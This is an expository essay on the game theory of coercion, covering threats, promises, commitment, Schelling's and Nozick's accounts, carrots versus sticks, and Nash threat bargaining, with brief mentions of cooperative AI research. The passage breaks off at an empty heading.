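# When coercion is rational: threats and cooperation in game theory, and what they imply for hostile AI

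## What coercion is, and the games used to study it

Coercion means getting something from another agent by threatening to leave them worse off than if the coercer had stayed away. A robber with a gun does it, and so does a government that jails people who will not pay their taxes. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and military strategists have studied why one agent would threaten another when both could gain by cooperating.

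AI researchers have also taken up the question, because software agents increasingly act for people among agents with different goals. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research into how machines and people can improve their joint welfare. They cautioned that some of the abilities needed for cooperation are closely related to those needed for coercion. For example, an agent that can commit itself to keeping a bargain can often use the same means to commit itself to carrying out a threat.

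### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each player gets depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and the payoff structure lists every player's payoff in every possible outcome. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best response to the others. No player can then gain by changing only their own strategy, even if the outcome is very bad for everyone.

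A rational player picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by how likely each one is. The player can have any goals, so someone who wants to harm others can be as rational as someone who wants to help them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling based his theory of threats on this kind of assumption, while granting that the results might prove "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature".

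Games differ in how far the players' goals overlap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* separates fully cooperative games, in which what is good for one player is equally good for the others, from fully competitive ones, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Most of life falls between these extremes, in what game theorists call mixed-motive games. Threats make sense in these games because the players have something to bargain over, unlike players with exactly opposite goals, and a reason to threaten each other, unlike players with exactly the same goals.

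Three small mixed-motive games come up repeatedly in this literature. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. The numbers are illustrative, and each game's basic structure depends mostly on how they rank.

The Prisoner's Dilemma grew out of work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but paroled early, and if neither does, both get token sentences.

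| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row confesses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column stays silent, Row gets 5 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If Column confesses, Row gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Row therefore does better by confessing (or "defecting", in the general version) whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. The only equilibrium is for both to confess, which gives each of them 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both stayed silent. This doesn't depend on the players being selfish, since two charities with different aims can face the same problem if the payoffs measure progress towards those aims.

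The prisoner who confesses is not coercing the other one. The confession does harm, cutting a silent partner's payoff from 3 to 0, but the prisoner demands nothing. The two cannot talk, and neither has made the harm depend on what the other does.

This game involves coercion only if someone attaches a consequence to someone else's choice. A game in which one player can add a reward or penalty to another player's choice is called an incentive game. Suppose a gang boss will punish anyone who confesses, which lowers that person's payoff by 3. Confessing now yields 2 instead of 5 against a silent partner and −2 instead of 1 against a confessing one, so both prisoners keep quiet and get 3 each. Governments do something similar with taxes. *A Primer on Game Theory*, published by W. W. Norton, gives the example of national defence, which everyone wants but would rather have others pay for, until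 the state makes them pay. So a coercive threat from outside can make cooperation possible.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

These are the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with the two lowest swapped, so the best response to a driver who will not swerve is now to swerve. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other does not, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves at random with probability 1/3. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 5/3, so neither driver can gain by changing, and they crash in four games out of nine.

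Theorists of nuclear deterrence have long used Chicken to model two nuclear rivals, since conflict is the worst outcome for both (*Perfect Deterrence Theory* traces this practice). The Vietnamese faced similar payoffs in a standoff at sea with Chinese vessels, recounted in W. W. Norton's *Interactions*. The Chinese demanded that they leave. Staying would bring the Vietnamese their best outcome if the Chinese backed down and their worst if the Chinese carried out their threat. The Vietnamese boat apparently took the risk, and it collided with a Chinese vessel.

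The Stag Hunt has less conflict in it. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. With these numbers there is also a third, in which each hunter randomizes and chooses the stag 60% of the time. Neither hunter gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but each may doubt that the other will turn up. A hunter who thinks the chance of the other coming is below 60% does better with the hare, because a 60% chance of 5 is worth 3 on average, the same as a hare. The hunters therefore need reassurance that the other will come, and a threat is an odd way to provide it.

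### Threats, promises and warnings

A threat is a declared intention to harm the target if they do not comply, and a promise is a declared intention to reward them if they do. Schelling's definition of a threat also requires that the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. They make the threat to change the other player's choice beforehand.

In one of his examples, Column moves first and picks left or right. Row sees the choice and answers with up or down.

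| Schelling's example | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row answers up | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Row answers down | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If neither player announces anything beforehand, Column reasons backwards from Row's replies. Row would answer left with up, getting 2 instead of 1, and Column would get 5. Row would answer right with down, getting 5 instead of 4, and Column would get 0. Column therefore picks left, and Row gets 2. If Row threatens to answer left with down, the threat is genuine, because Row would lose a point by carrying it out. But it fails even if Column believes it. Left would now give Column 1, which is still better than the 0 Column would get when Row answers right with down. Row must also promise to answer right with up, and would give up a point by keeping that promise. Column would then get 4 from right and only 1 from left, so Column picks right and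 both players get 4.

Column would rather have faced neither declaration and kept the 5. The promise benefits Column only once the threat is in place, which may be why Schelling thought the exact definition of a promise was "not obvious". The strategy works only if Column believes both declarations, that is, if both are credible.

If the robbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma moved in turn, the second to move could say, "I'll keep quiet if you do, and confess if you confess." Only the first half, the promise, commits the second robber to something they wouldn't otherwise do, since keeping quiet would earn them 3 and confessing would earn them 5. The second half describes what they would do anyway, though it sounds like a threat, because after a confession they would get 1 for confessing and 0 for keeping quiet. Schelling noticed that in games of this form, when players move in turn, the second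 must have the power to promise.

Schelling suggested the word "warning" for a statement that you will do something you already have an incentive to do. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning if you would call them anyway, whereas telling the trespasser that you will shoot is a threat. The distinction is less clear when someone issues a true warning in order to change behaviour. For example, an employer might announce before a union vote that the factory will close if the union wins. This is a threat if the employer would prefer to stay open and has committed to closing only to sway the vote, and a warning if the employer would prefer to close and says so purely to inform. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout that follows Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject, lists as disputed the case in between, where the employer really would close but makes the announcement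 to deter. By Schelling's test this is still a warning, because the employer has an incentive to close regardless.

Nozick's essay has shaped most later philosophy on the subject. In the slightly simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A when P, aiming to stop Q, credibly tells Q that P will bring about something that makes doing A worse for Q than not doing it, and Q holds back partly for that reason. On this account, a threat that Q defies is only attempted coercion. Most theorists agree that coercion requires the threat to succeed, but Kiener notes in *Coercion* that many who study the coercer's technique, rather than whether coercion excuses the victim, drop this requirement. Anyone asking when threats are rational has reason to drop it too, because an agent must decide whether to threaten before it knows whether the threat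 will work.

### Brute force

Nozick also left out direct physical force, and theorists disagree here again. Some treat imprisonment as the clearest example of coercion. But there is good reason to separate force from coercion when studying strategy. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, describes the difference as one between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force takes or destroys something without the other side's compliance. It has to overcome the victim's strength but can ignore the victim's wishes, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. A threat needs a victim who has something to lose, understands the demand and expects to be spared after complying, because a victim who is certain to die either way has no reason to comply.

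Unlike force, which works by being used, a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Force can also get only what requires no help from the victim. An officer can disable a man with a blow, but to get him to jail without carrying him, the officer uses a painful hold that eases as long as he walks. According to Schelling, Genghis Khan used both methods. Early on he exterminated those he defeated, to be rid of them. Later he marched captives in front of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill their own people first.

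The example also shows that coercion depends on whether violence is meant to change a decision, rather than on the amount of violence. Schelling argued that coercion can work only if the two sides' interests are not wholly opposed. In his account, the coercer must care more about what the victim can do than about the victim's pain, and complying must be less bad for the victim than the threatened harm. An agent that wants its victim gone has no use for a threat. Hostility is the broader term, covering threatening, harming or disabling others for any reason.

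### Threat or offer?

Threats and ordinary sales can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a drug company selling a cure. They differ in what the target would have had otherwise, which philosophers call the baseline. The usual test is whether the outcome the target likes less is worse than that baseline. The robber is making a threat because a victim who refuses gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home. A patient who refuses the drug company stays ill, as they would have without the proposal, so the company is making an offer.

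But "otherwise" has several meanings. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the target prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book that became the standard treatment, compared the proposal with what the target is entitled to. That gives the right answer in the slave case, but Kiener points out that it makes it awkward to describe a police officer's lawful "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercion.

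Harry Frankfurt objected to using the usual course of events as a baseline for a different reason. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but has only made them a worse offer. Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), calls this the "subtraction baseline", and it resembles the definition of coercion at the start of this section. Without the slave owner there would be no beating, so the proposal is a threat. Without the merchant there would be no bread, so the more expensive loaf is still an offer. Without the officer nobody would shoot, so the officer coerces, whether or not the coercion is justified.

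This baseline seems badly wrong when an employer says "sleep with me or I will fire you". Removing the employer also removes the job, so the test classifies the proposal as an offer. If we instead remove only the proposal, the job continues and the proposal correctly counts as a threat. But no single rule of subtraction gets both this case and the slave case right, because removing only the proposal in the slave case leaves the morning beatings in place, which makes that proposal an offer.

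A payoff table also cannot show whether a proposal is extortion or a hard bargain. That depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened had one player never turned up, or never spoken. The table lists only what follows from each choice in the game, so the analyst has to supply the baseline separately. The label does not change the target's best response, because a rational target complies whenever complying has a higher payoff than refusing.

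There are three main views on why the other side would choose to threaten at all. The first is that an agent threatens when the structure of the game gives a threat a higher payoff than an offer. The second is that rational agents settle, because a fight destroys value they could have divided between them. The third is that an agent threatens or cooperates because of a disposition, a tendency it learned earlier and brings to the game whether or not it benefits the agent there.

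## The view that payoffs decide: when a threat pays better than an offer

On the first view, a player chooses between a threat and an offer by comparing what each would earn, which requires neither malice nor goodwill. Threats have an advantage because, as Schelling observed, someone who makes a promise gives something up when it works, while someone who makes a threat does so when it fails. An employer who offers a bonus for finishing early has to pay it whenever someone finishes early, but one who threatens to sack anyone who finishes late pays nothing if everyone is on time.

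The same goes for misjudging how large an offer or threat needs to be. A buyer who offers more than the seller would have accepted loses the difference, but a coercer who threatens more harm than necessary usually loses nothing, because the coercer doesn't have to carry out the threat if the target gives in.

### A worked example

Suppose a proposer wants something that is worth 10 to them and would cost the target 4 to provide. The proposer can buy it for 5, which leaves both better off, or threaten a punishment that would cost the target 6 and the proposer 2.

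| Outcome | Proposer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The target sells for 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The target gives in to a threat | 10 | −4 |
| The target refuses and the proposer punishes | −2 | −6 |
| The target refuses and the proposer backs down | 0 | 0 |

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes blackmail in much the same way. The victim can resist or comply, and the blackmailer can accept the answer or punish the victim.

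A threat can work even when punishment is uncertain. The target loses 4 by complying, while refusing carries an expected loss of 6 multiplied by the chance of punishment. The target therefore does better to comply when that chance exceeds 4/6, or two-thirds. In general, the threshold is the loss from complying divided by the threatened harm, so the coercer can lower it by demanding less or threatening greater harm.

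*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), a paper drawn from the same 1959 lecture series, calls a threshold of this kind the "critical risk." In its nuclear war example, the Soviet critical risk is the probability of an American first strike that would leave the Soviet Union indifferent between attacking and waiting. Ellsberg considered a proposal to station missiles in Europe that could do great damage if fired first but that a surprise attack could easily destroy. They would make it much worse for the Soviets to be struck first and only slightly worse for them to strike first. This would lower the Soviet critical risk, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack could set off a Soviet one. A greater power to harm therefore doesn't always make the other side more compliant, because a real target may be able to attack first, while the target in the table can only comply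 or refuse.

Suppose the proposer has committed to punishing any refusal and thinks the target will yield with probability q. The threat earns 10 if the target yields and loses 2 if not, for an average of 12q − 2. The purchase earns a certain 5, so the threat is better when q exceeds 7/12, or about 58%. If the proposer could haggle the price down to just over 4, the purchase would earn almost 6, and q would have to exceed about 67%. But if the proposer has nothing to offer, the alternative earns zero, and the threat is better whenever q exceeds 1/6, or about 17%.

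These figures apply only if the proposer already has the means to punish. If those means cost 3 to acquire, the proposer pays that whether or not the threat works, so the threat beats buying at 5 only if q exceeds 5/6.

### Why believed threats still fail

A target with the payoffs in the table will always yield if it believes the commitment, but Schelling gave several reasons for letting q fall below 100%. The coercer may have misjudged what the target wants, or the message may not get through. The target may already have committed to refusing, or may be unable to do what the coercer demands.

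The coercer may not know whether the punishment would hurt. *The Design and Price of Influence* (Boleslavsky and Kolb, 2025) models a firm that can run studies to sway a decision-maker and sells this service to an interest group. If the group doesn't pay, the firm can commit to a study that may push the decision-maker towards a policy the group dislikes. This threat gains the firm nothing if every possible client prefers both new policies to the status quo. If some clients would hate one of the policies, the threat can extract money from them. But clients who favour that policy then have less reason to pay, since they may get it for free.

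When a threat might fail, the proposer has a reason to scale it down. Suppose punishing would lower the proposer's payoff by 30 instead of 2, and 70% of targets yield. A threat of certain punishment gains 7 on average from targets who yield and loses 9 on those who don't, so it isn't worth making. But the proposer could commit to punishing a refusal with 70% probability. This is still above the target's two-thirds threshold, so the same targets yield, but the expected loss falls to 6.3 and the threat gains 0.7 on average. Schelling called this a "fractional threat". He assumes that the chance of failure stays the same when the threat shrinks. That is reasonable if threats fail because messages get lost, but less so if targets differ in how much punishment they will risk, because fewer of them then yield to a smaller threat.

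The gain from fractional threats may also be small. In a numerical example by the political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a defender who can threaten only certain war should give way once the chance of facing a determined challenger passes 80%. Being able to threaten a risk of war instead raises that threshold to 83%.

Some threats are dangerous even when they work. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls out a gun. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car is already going too fast, so the driver has to risk a crash before the hitchhiker can comply. Similarly, a watchdog that bites trespassers may also bite people who aren't trespassing.

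### When no trade is possible

In the example so far, the proposer could have bought what they wanted. If the target would lose 14 by complying instead of 4, no price suits both, because the proposer would pay at most 10 and the target would accept no less than 14. A threat can still work if the threatened harm also rises, from 6 to 15. The target then does better to comply when the chance of punishment exceeds 14/15, or about 93%. If the target complies, the proposer gains 10 and the target loses 14, so together they are 4 worse off than if the proposer had left the target alone.

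This is the strongest case for the view that payoffs decide. There are no gains from trade here to protect against threats, so a player who cares only about their own payoff will threaten if they can make the threat believable. In *Carrots versus sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009) concluded that punishments are a more dangerous tool than rewards in the hands of a ruler who doesn't have the people's interests at heart. They reasoned that a ruler who relies on rewards can bring about only changes that leave nobody worse off, since people will turn down a reward that doesn't make up for what they lose. A ruler who relies on punishments can enforce demands that harm people more than they benefit anyone.

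If this target has money, both sides would prefer a ransom of 12 to compliance, since the coercer would get 12 instead of 10 and the target would lose 12 instead of 14. A threat can therefore turn into a negotiation, and John Nash modeled how threats shift the terms of a bargain.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The main objection is that the proposer may have no reason to carry out the threat once the target refuses. In the first version of the example, the proposer can then punish the target and lose 2, or walk away with 0. If the two will never meet again and nobody is watching, the proposer gains nothing by punishing, so a rational proposer walks away. A target who understands this won't believe the threat and will refuse.

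The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium. If the proposer's strategy is to punish any refusal, the target's best response is to comply, so the proposer never has to carry out the punishment. But if the target did refuse, the proposer would abandon this plan, because punishing would leave the proposer worse off. Game theorists often rule out such plans by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response at every point the game could reach, a stricter condition called subgame perfection. In the one-shot game, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that the target refuses and the proposer backs down.

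Offers have the same weakness. Once the target has complied, a buyer who has promised 5 would rather keep the money. But there are more remedies for broken promises than for empty threats. The two sides can exchange goods and money at the same time, or sign a contract. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets the corporation make promises that others will believe. Courts enforce contracts to pay, but they won't make a blackmailer carry out a threat. So where the law works well, the objection counts more against threats than against offers.

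#### Commitment

The usual reply is that a coercer can arrange to lose something by backing down. In the example, the coercer loses 2 by punishing, so it must stand to lose more than 2 by backing down. If it would lose 3, it does better to punish a refusal, and a target who knows this will comply. The coercer then loses neither amount. Schelling suggested several ways of creating such a penalty, including staking one's reputation or signing a contract with a third party. A coercer can also hand the decision to an agent who earns a salary for punishing and doesn't bear the losses, or remove the option of backing down, as a driver does by going too fast to stop.

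Slantchev gives a numerical example of the last of these, in a crisis with the structure of Chicken. If both rivals escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, that side gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium where each side escalates with probability 20%, each loses 0.2 on average. A player who first visibly destroys their own ability to back down gets 1, because the rival's best response is to give way.

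A threat can work even if the punishment would hurt the coercer more than the target. Suppose punishing would cause the proposer a loss of 20, over three times the target's loss of 6. A target who believes the proposer can't back out still gives in, because giving in means a loss of only 4. Schelling illustrates this with an example from an old history of India. The Bhats and Charans, revered as bards in the west of the country, carried treasure safely through places where a strong armed escort would have been insufficient. If robbers approached, they threatened to wound or kill themselves, and few robbers were willing to be responsible for that.

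*Factors of extortion scenarios*, a page on the website s-risks.org, nevertheless says that extortion is favoured when the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. This is consistent with Schelling's argument if threats can fail. When punishing the target costs the coercer 20, a threat that is certain to be carried out on refusal has to succeed more than five times out of six to beat buying at 5, compared with seven times out of twelve when punishing costs 2. A higher cost also means that the coercer has to find a larger penalty to impose on itself for backing down.

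Targets can use commitment too. A time lock on a bank vault leaves the staff unable to obey a robber, and some trucks carry a notice that the driver can't control the alarm or locks. Targets can also make themselves impossible to reach, since a kidnapper who can't contact the family can't demand a ransom. But the target has to do this before the coercer commits. If each commits without knowing that the other has, the target refuses, the coercer punishes, and they end up with the worst outcome in the table.

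A commitment also has to hold after the target refuses, when the threat has failed and both sides would like a way out. If the terms are vague, the coercer can decide that the target hasn't quite crossed the line, and a target who foresees this won't take the threat seriously. Schelling therefore advised tying a threat to acts that everyone can see, even if those acts matter little in themselves. For example, a rule against carrying weapons is easier to enforce than a rule against intending to use them.

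#### Doubt

Ellsberg listed binding oneself and putting up a forfeit among the main techniques for making a threat plausible. His other two work on the target's beliefs: the blackmailer can make the victim unsure what a rational blackmailer would do, or can seem irrational. (He added that some blackmailers, such as Hitler, really are irrational.)

A threat can work even if the target isn't sure it will be carried out, because the target in the example gives in once the chance of punishment reaches two-thirds. Suppose that 70% of the people who make such threats are vengeful enough to carry them out, and that the target can't tell them from the rest. The target should then give in to everyone, including the 30% who are bluffing. But this makes bluffing attractive, and once bluffers are more than a third of those making threats, targets should stop giving in.

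It is also hard to seem irrational on purpose. According to Slantchev, President Nixon once told Henry Kissinger that it would be good if the Soviets and the North Vietnamese thought the president was out of control and might use nuclear weapons, but the strategy did not work.

#### Reputation

A coercer who expects to meet more targets is playing a larger game than the one in the one-shot table, and may punish one refusal to influence later targets. In the example, punishing lowers the coercer's payoff by 2, and a later success raises it by 10. With one more target to come, punishing is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the target yields by more than 20 percentage points. With five more, an increase of just over 4 points for each is enough.

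Slantchev cautioned that this works only if the players care enough about the future, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and treat behaviour in one area as evidence about another. He thought these conditions were hard to meet. If everyone knows which encounter will be the last, the coercer has no future dealings to protect in it, so its threat there is empty. The coercer then has no reason to build a reputation in the encounter before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier encounter, back to the first. This argument is much weaker when nobody knows when the dealings will end, or when targets are unsure what the coercer really prefers.

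A coercer with only one large threat can sometimes divide it into smaller ones, creating a series of encounters. In Schelling's example, cutting off all foreign aid would hurt the donor so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. If the donor instead cuts aid slightly after each small misuse of funds, the first few cuts do the donor little harm and show that more will follow. Targets can also act in small steps. A rival who would never dare invade may send advisers, then equipment, then a few brigades, with each step too small to justify the promised war. Slantchev and others call these "salami tactics".

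#### Punishments that pay for themselves

A coercer who profits from punishing is easy to believe. If punishing a refusal gains the proposer 3 instead of losing them 2, the target has good reason to expect the punishment, and by Schelling's definition the proposer is issuing a warning rather than a threat.

But if punishing is still profitable after the target has complied, the proposer can take the 10 and then punish anyway to collect another 3. The target would then lose 10 by complying and only 6 by refusing, and so will refuse. To prevent this, the proposer must make a believable promise not to punish a target who complies, which is as hard for the proposer as for anyone else. The problem disappears if compliance removes the profit in punishing. For example, a creditor who would gain by seizing a debtor's car gains nothing by seizing it once the debtor has paid, at least if the law protects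 people who have paid.

The objection about empty threats therefore holds against a coercer who has only words, faces a well-informed target and will never meet a similar target again. Any other coercer may be able to make the threat credible by staking something on carrying it out, if losing that stake would hurt them more than carrying out the punishment.

### One punishment and many targets

The advantage of threats grows with the number of targets. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, pointed out that someone who pays a reward has used it up, while someone whose threat works still has the punishment and can threaten the next target with it. In one example, a criminal threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, the criminal repeats the threat the next day, and after a second payment the owner has spent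 $180 to save a $100 painting. In another, a dictator rules six billion people with a single bullet, because each person complies to avoid being the one shot.

Suppose the proposer in the first example faces ten targets but can punish only one of them. Paying all ten 5 each to comply would cost 50. Instead, the proposer puts the targets in order and commits to punishing the first one on the list who refuses. The first target would certainly lose 6 by refusing but only 4 by complying, so they comply. The second target expects this and knows they would be punished if they refused, so they comply too. The same reasoning applies to every other target. The proposer collects 100 without having to punish anyone.

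If the targets could make a binding agreement, they would all refuse. One of them would lose 6, but if they split that loss, each would lose 0.6 instead of the 4 they would each lose by complying. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest proved that the multiplication effect disappears when the targets can cooperate like this, and they used this result to explain why rulers divide their subjects and impose curfews.

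The threat also depends on the order of the list. Suppose the proposer instead commits to punishing one refuser at random. A lone refuser still loses 6, but if two refuse together, each has an even chance of losing 6. Their average loss is 3, which is better than complying. The game now has two equilibria, one in which everyone complies and one in which everyone refuses. The targets can reach the second without compensating each other if each expects the rest to refuse.

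The coercer might respond by acquiring the means to punish everyone, but mass punishment can be very expensive. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) models a manager who wants workers to check a new technology before they use it. The manager can't see whether they have checked, but can replace those whose work fails. Each replacement costs more than the last, because the nearby qualified candidates run out. When few workers have access to the technology, the threat of replacement makes them check. When more than a certain number have access, the manager gives up on punishing anyone, and the workers skip the check.

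In Tenev's model, the manager can commit in advance, so a threat to punish failure is credible. But the workers' checks sometimes give the wrong answer, so even diligent workers can fail together, and the manager would then have to replace a large part of the staff. Tenev applied the model to the formulas banks used to price mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and to employees who use generative AI without checking its output.

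People have long known that numbers protect them. Tenev mentions sailors in eighteenth-century Europe who signed complaints in a circle, so that no name came first and the captain had no obvious ringleader to punish. Farmers in Japan did the same. Tenev suggests that the manager punish people in an order everyone knows, such as seniority, which works like the list in the ten-target example. In any group that plans to shirk, the most senior member expects to be punished first and drops out, and then the next most senior does the same.

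### When rewards are cheaper

An offer costs the proposer a reward when someone complies, and a threat costs the proposer a punishment when someone refuses, so the cheaper method depends on how many people comply. In the first example, an offer costs 5 for each person who complies, and a threat costs 2 for each person who refuses. If 5% of people comply under either method, offers cost an average of 0.25 per person and threats cost 1.90. If 90% comply, offers cost 4.50 and threats cost 0.20. The two methods cost the same when two-sevenths of people comply. If a reward and a punishment cost the same to administer, that share is one half, as *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) explains.

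Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest argue that a ruler may settle for less than half of people complying, even when a larger reward or punishment would bring in the rest, because the ruler often doesn't know who ought to comply. Suppose compliance is worth $100 to society, and costs one person $90 and another $110. The ruler wants only the first to comply but can't tell them apart. The problem is worse for a rule such as "compose good music", which most people couldn't follow at any reasonable cost. Punishing everyone who failed would be expensive and pointless, so societies reward the few who succeed. For similar reasons, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci predicted in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013) that societies will use rewards more as work becomes more specialized.

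Mistakes also strengthen the case for rewards, because a threat that everyone obeys costs the ruler nothing only if the ruler never punishes the wrong person. If everyone complies but the ruler misjudges 10% of them, a system of punishments penalizes that 10%, while a system of rewards pays the other 90%. Rewards are then cheaper only if each costs less than a ninth as much as a punishment. Risk aversion strengthens the case for threats. When the ruler checks only some people but makes no mistakes, people who obey a threat are certain to avoid punishment, but people who work for a reward may not get it. Cautious people therefore respond more strongly to a threat than to an offer of the same size.

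A ruler who can use both rewards and punishments might switch between them as compliance spreads. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues studied this in *First carrot, then stick* (2015), using a public goods game. Cooperators pay into a common pool, the pool grows, and everyone gets an equal share whether they paid or not. An institution has a fixed budget to divide between rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors. Players gradually move towards whichever strategy earns more.

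The best policy was to spend everything on rewards until half the population cooperated, and then to spend everything on punishment, because a fixed budget has more effect per person on a smaller group. Suppose there are ten players and a budget of 10, and each unit spent changes someone's payoff by one unit. With two cooperators, the institution can give each of them 5 or take 1.25 from each of the eight defectors. With eight cooperators, it can give each of them 1.25 or take 5 from each of the two defectors. If a unit spent on punishment changes payoffs more than a unit spent on rewards, the switch should come earlier.

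Chen and colleagues compared this policy with what people do in experiments. Players who can both reward and punish tend to start with rewards and move on to punishment, as in the policy, but they usually switch as contributions fall, after meeting people who give nothing. In the model, punishment should start after contributions have risen. They left open whether punishing when defection is widespread is a human error or a rational choice under conditions their model doesn't include.

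## How the power to hurt changes a bargain

A threat can shape an agreement without anyone carrying it out. For example, a union's power to strike can raise wages in a year without strikes, because both sides know what would happen if the talks broke down. In the one-shot example in the previous section, the target could only comply or refuse. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, studied what happens when the two sides can also bargain.

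### Nash's model

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's model as a game with two stages. First, each player chooses a threat, which is what they will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, which is what each player gets without an agreement. Then the players reach an agreement. Nash predicted that they would settle on the possible outcome that maximizes the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. Both players foresee this when they choose their threats.

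The rule is simpler if the players can transfer payoffs to each other, as they can with money. The product is then largest when both gain the same amount over the disagreement point, so they split the surplus evenly. Player 1 gets

(total + d₁ − d₂) / 2

where the total is the most the two can earn together. Player 2 gets the rest.

Suppose two firms can earn 10 from a joint project and nothing otherwise. Without threats, each gets 5. If the first firm threatens a punishment that would cost it 2 and the other firm 6, as in the one-shot example, the disagreement point becomes −2 and −6. An agreement is now worth 18 more than a breakdown, because it earns the firms 10 and spares them 8 in damage. They split this gain equally, so each gets 9 more than at the disagreement point, which leaves the first with 7 and the second with 3.

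| If the talks fail | First firm would get | Second firm would get | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both walk away | 0 | 0 | 5 and 5 |
| The first firm punishes at little cost to itself | −2 | −6 | 7 and 3 |
| The punishment hurts both equally | −4 | −4 | 5 and 5 |
| The punishment hurts the first firm more | −6 | −2 | 3 and 7 |

A threat helps the player who makes it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it would hurt that player. The player then gains half the difference.

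The Indian bards' threat to wound themselves could work, even though it would have hurt them far more than the robbers, because the robbers faced a fixed demand and only had to decide whether robbing the bards was worth the guilt. In Nash's model, the robbers could have asked for part of the treasure in return for leaving peacefully, and the bards would have been more desperate for a deal.

The second firm gets 3, which is more than it would have had without the first firm. It is still being coerced, because the threatened −6 is less than it would have had without the first firm. If there were no joint project, the total would be zero and the formula would give the first firm 2 and the second −2, so the second firm would be paying the first protection money.

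#### When both sides can threaten

The target can make threats too. One player chooses threats to maximize d₁ − d₂ and the other to minimize it, so their goals in choosing threats are exactly opposed, even though both want an agreement. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which one player has a hidden advantage.

| Kohlberg and Neyman's example | Column picks left | Column picks right |
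|---|---|---|
| Row picks top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Row picks bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The players can earn at most 3 together, and they divide it into 2 for Row and 1 for Column because Row can threaten to pick top. Whatever Column does, Row finishes 1 ahead by picking top and 1 behind by picking bottom. Without that threat, an even split of 1.5 each would seem natural, since each player can guarantee themselves an average of 0 by randomizing.

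With more than two players, someone who can spoil things for everyone becomes more powerful. Suppose four people will each get 1 if one of them, a regulator, approves a project, and 0 otherwise. Kohlberg and Neyman divide the group into two camps in every possible way and ask how much more the regulator's camp could get than the other. If the regulator is alone or has one ally, the best possible lead is 0, which the regulator can secure by blocking the project. With two allies, the regulator can approve it, and their camp gets 3 while the other gets 1, a lead of 2. If all four are in the same camp, they get 4 and the other camp gets nothing. The regulator receives the average of 0, 0, 2 and 4, which is 1.5, and the others receive about 0.83 each.

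With only one other person, the regulator gains nothing from the power to block, because both would lose the same amount if the regulator used it. In a very large group, the regulator's share is 25% of the group's output. For two regulators, Kohlberg and Neyman put the combined share at 42% if both must approve, but only 8.5% if approval from either one is enough. Penalties for blocking without good reason also weaken the regulator. If a single regulator in a very large group expects a penalty equal to half the lost output, their share falls from 25% to about 6%.

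### If the threats do not bind

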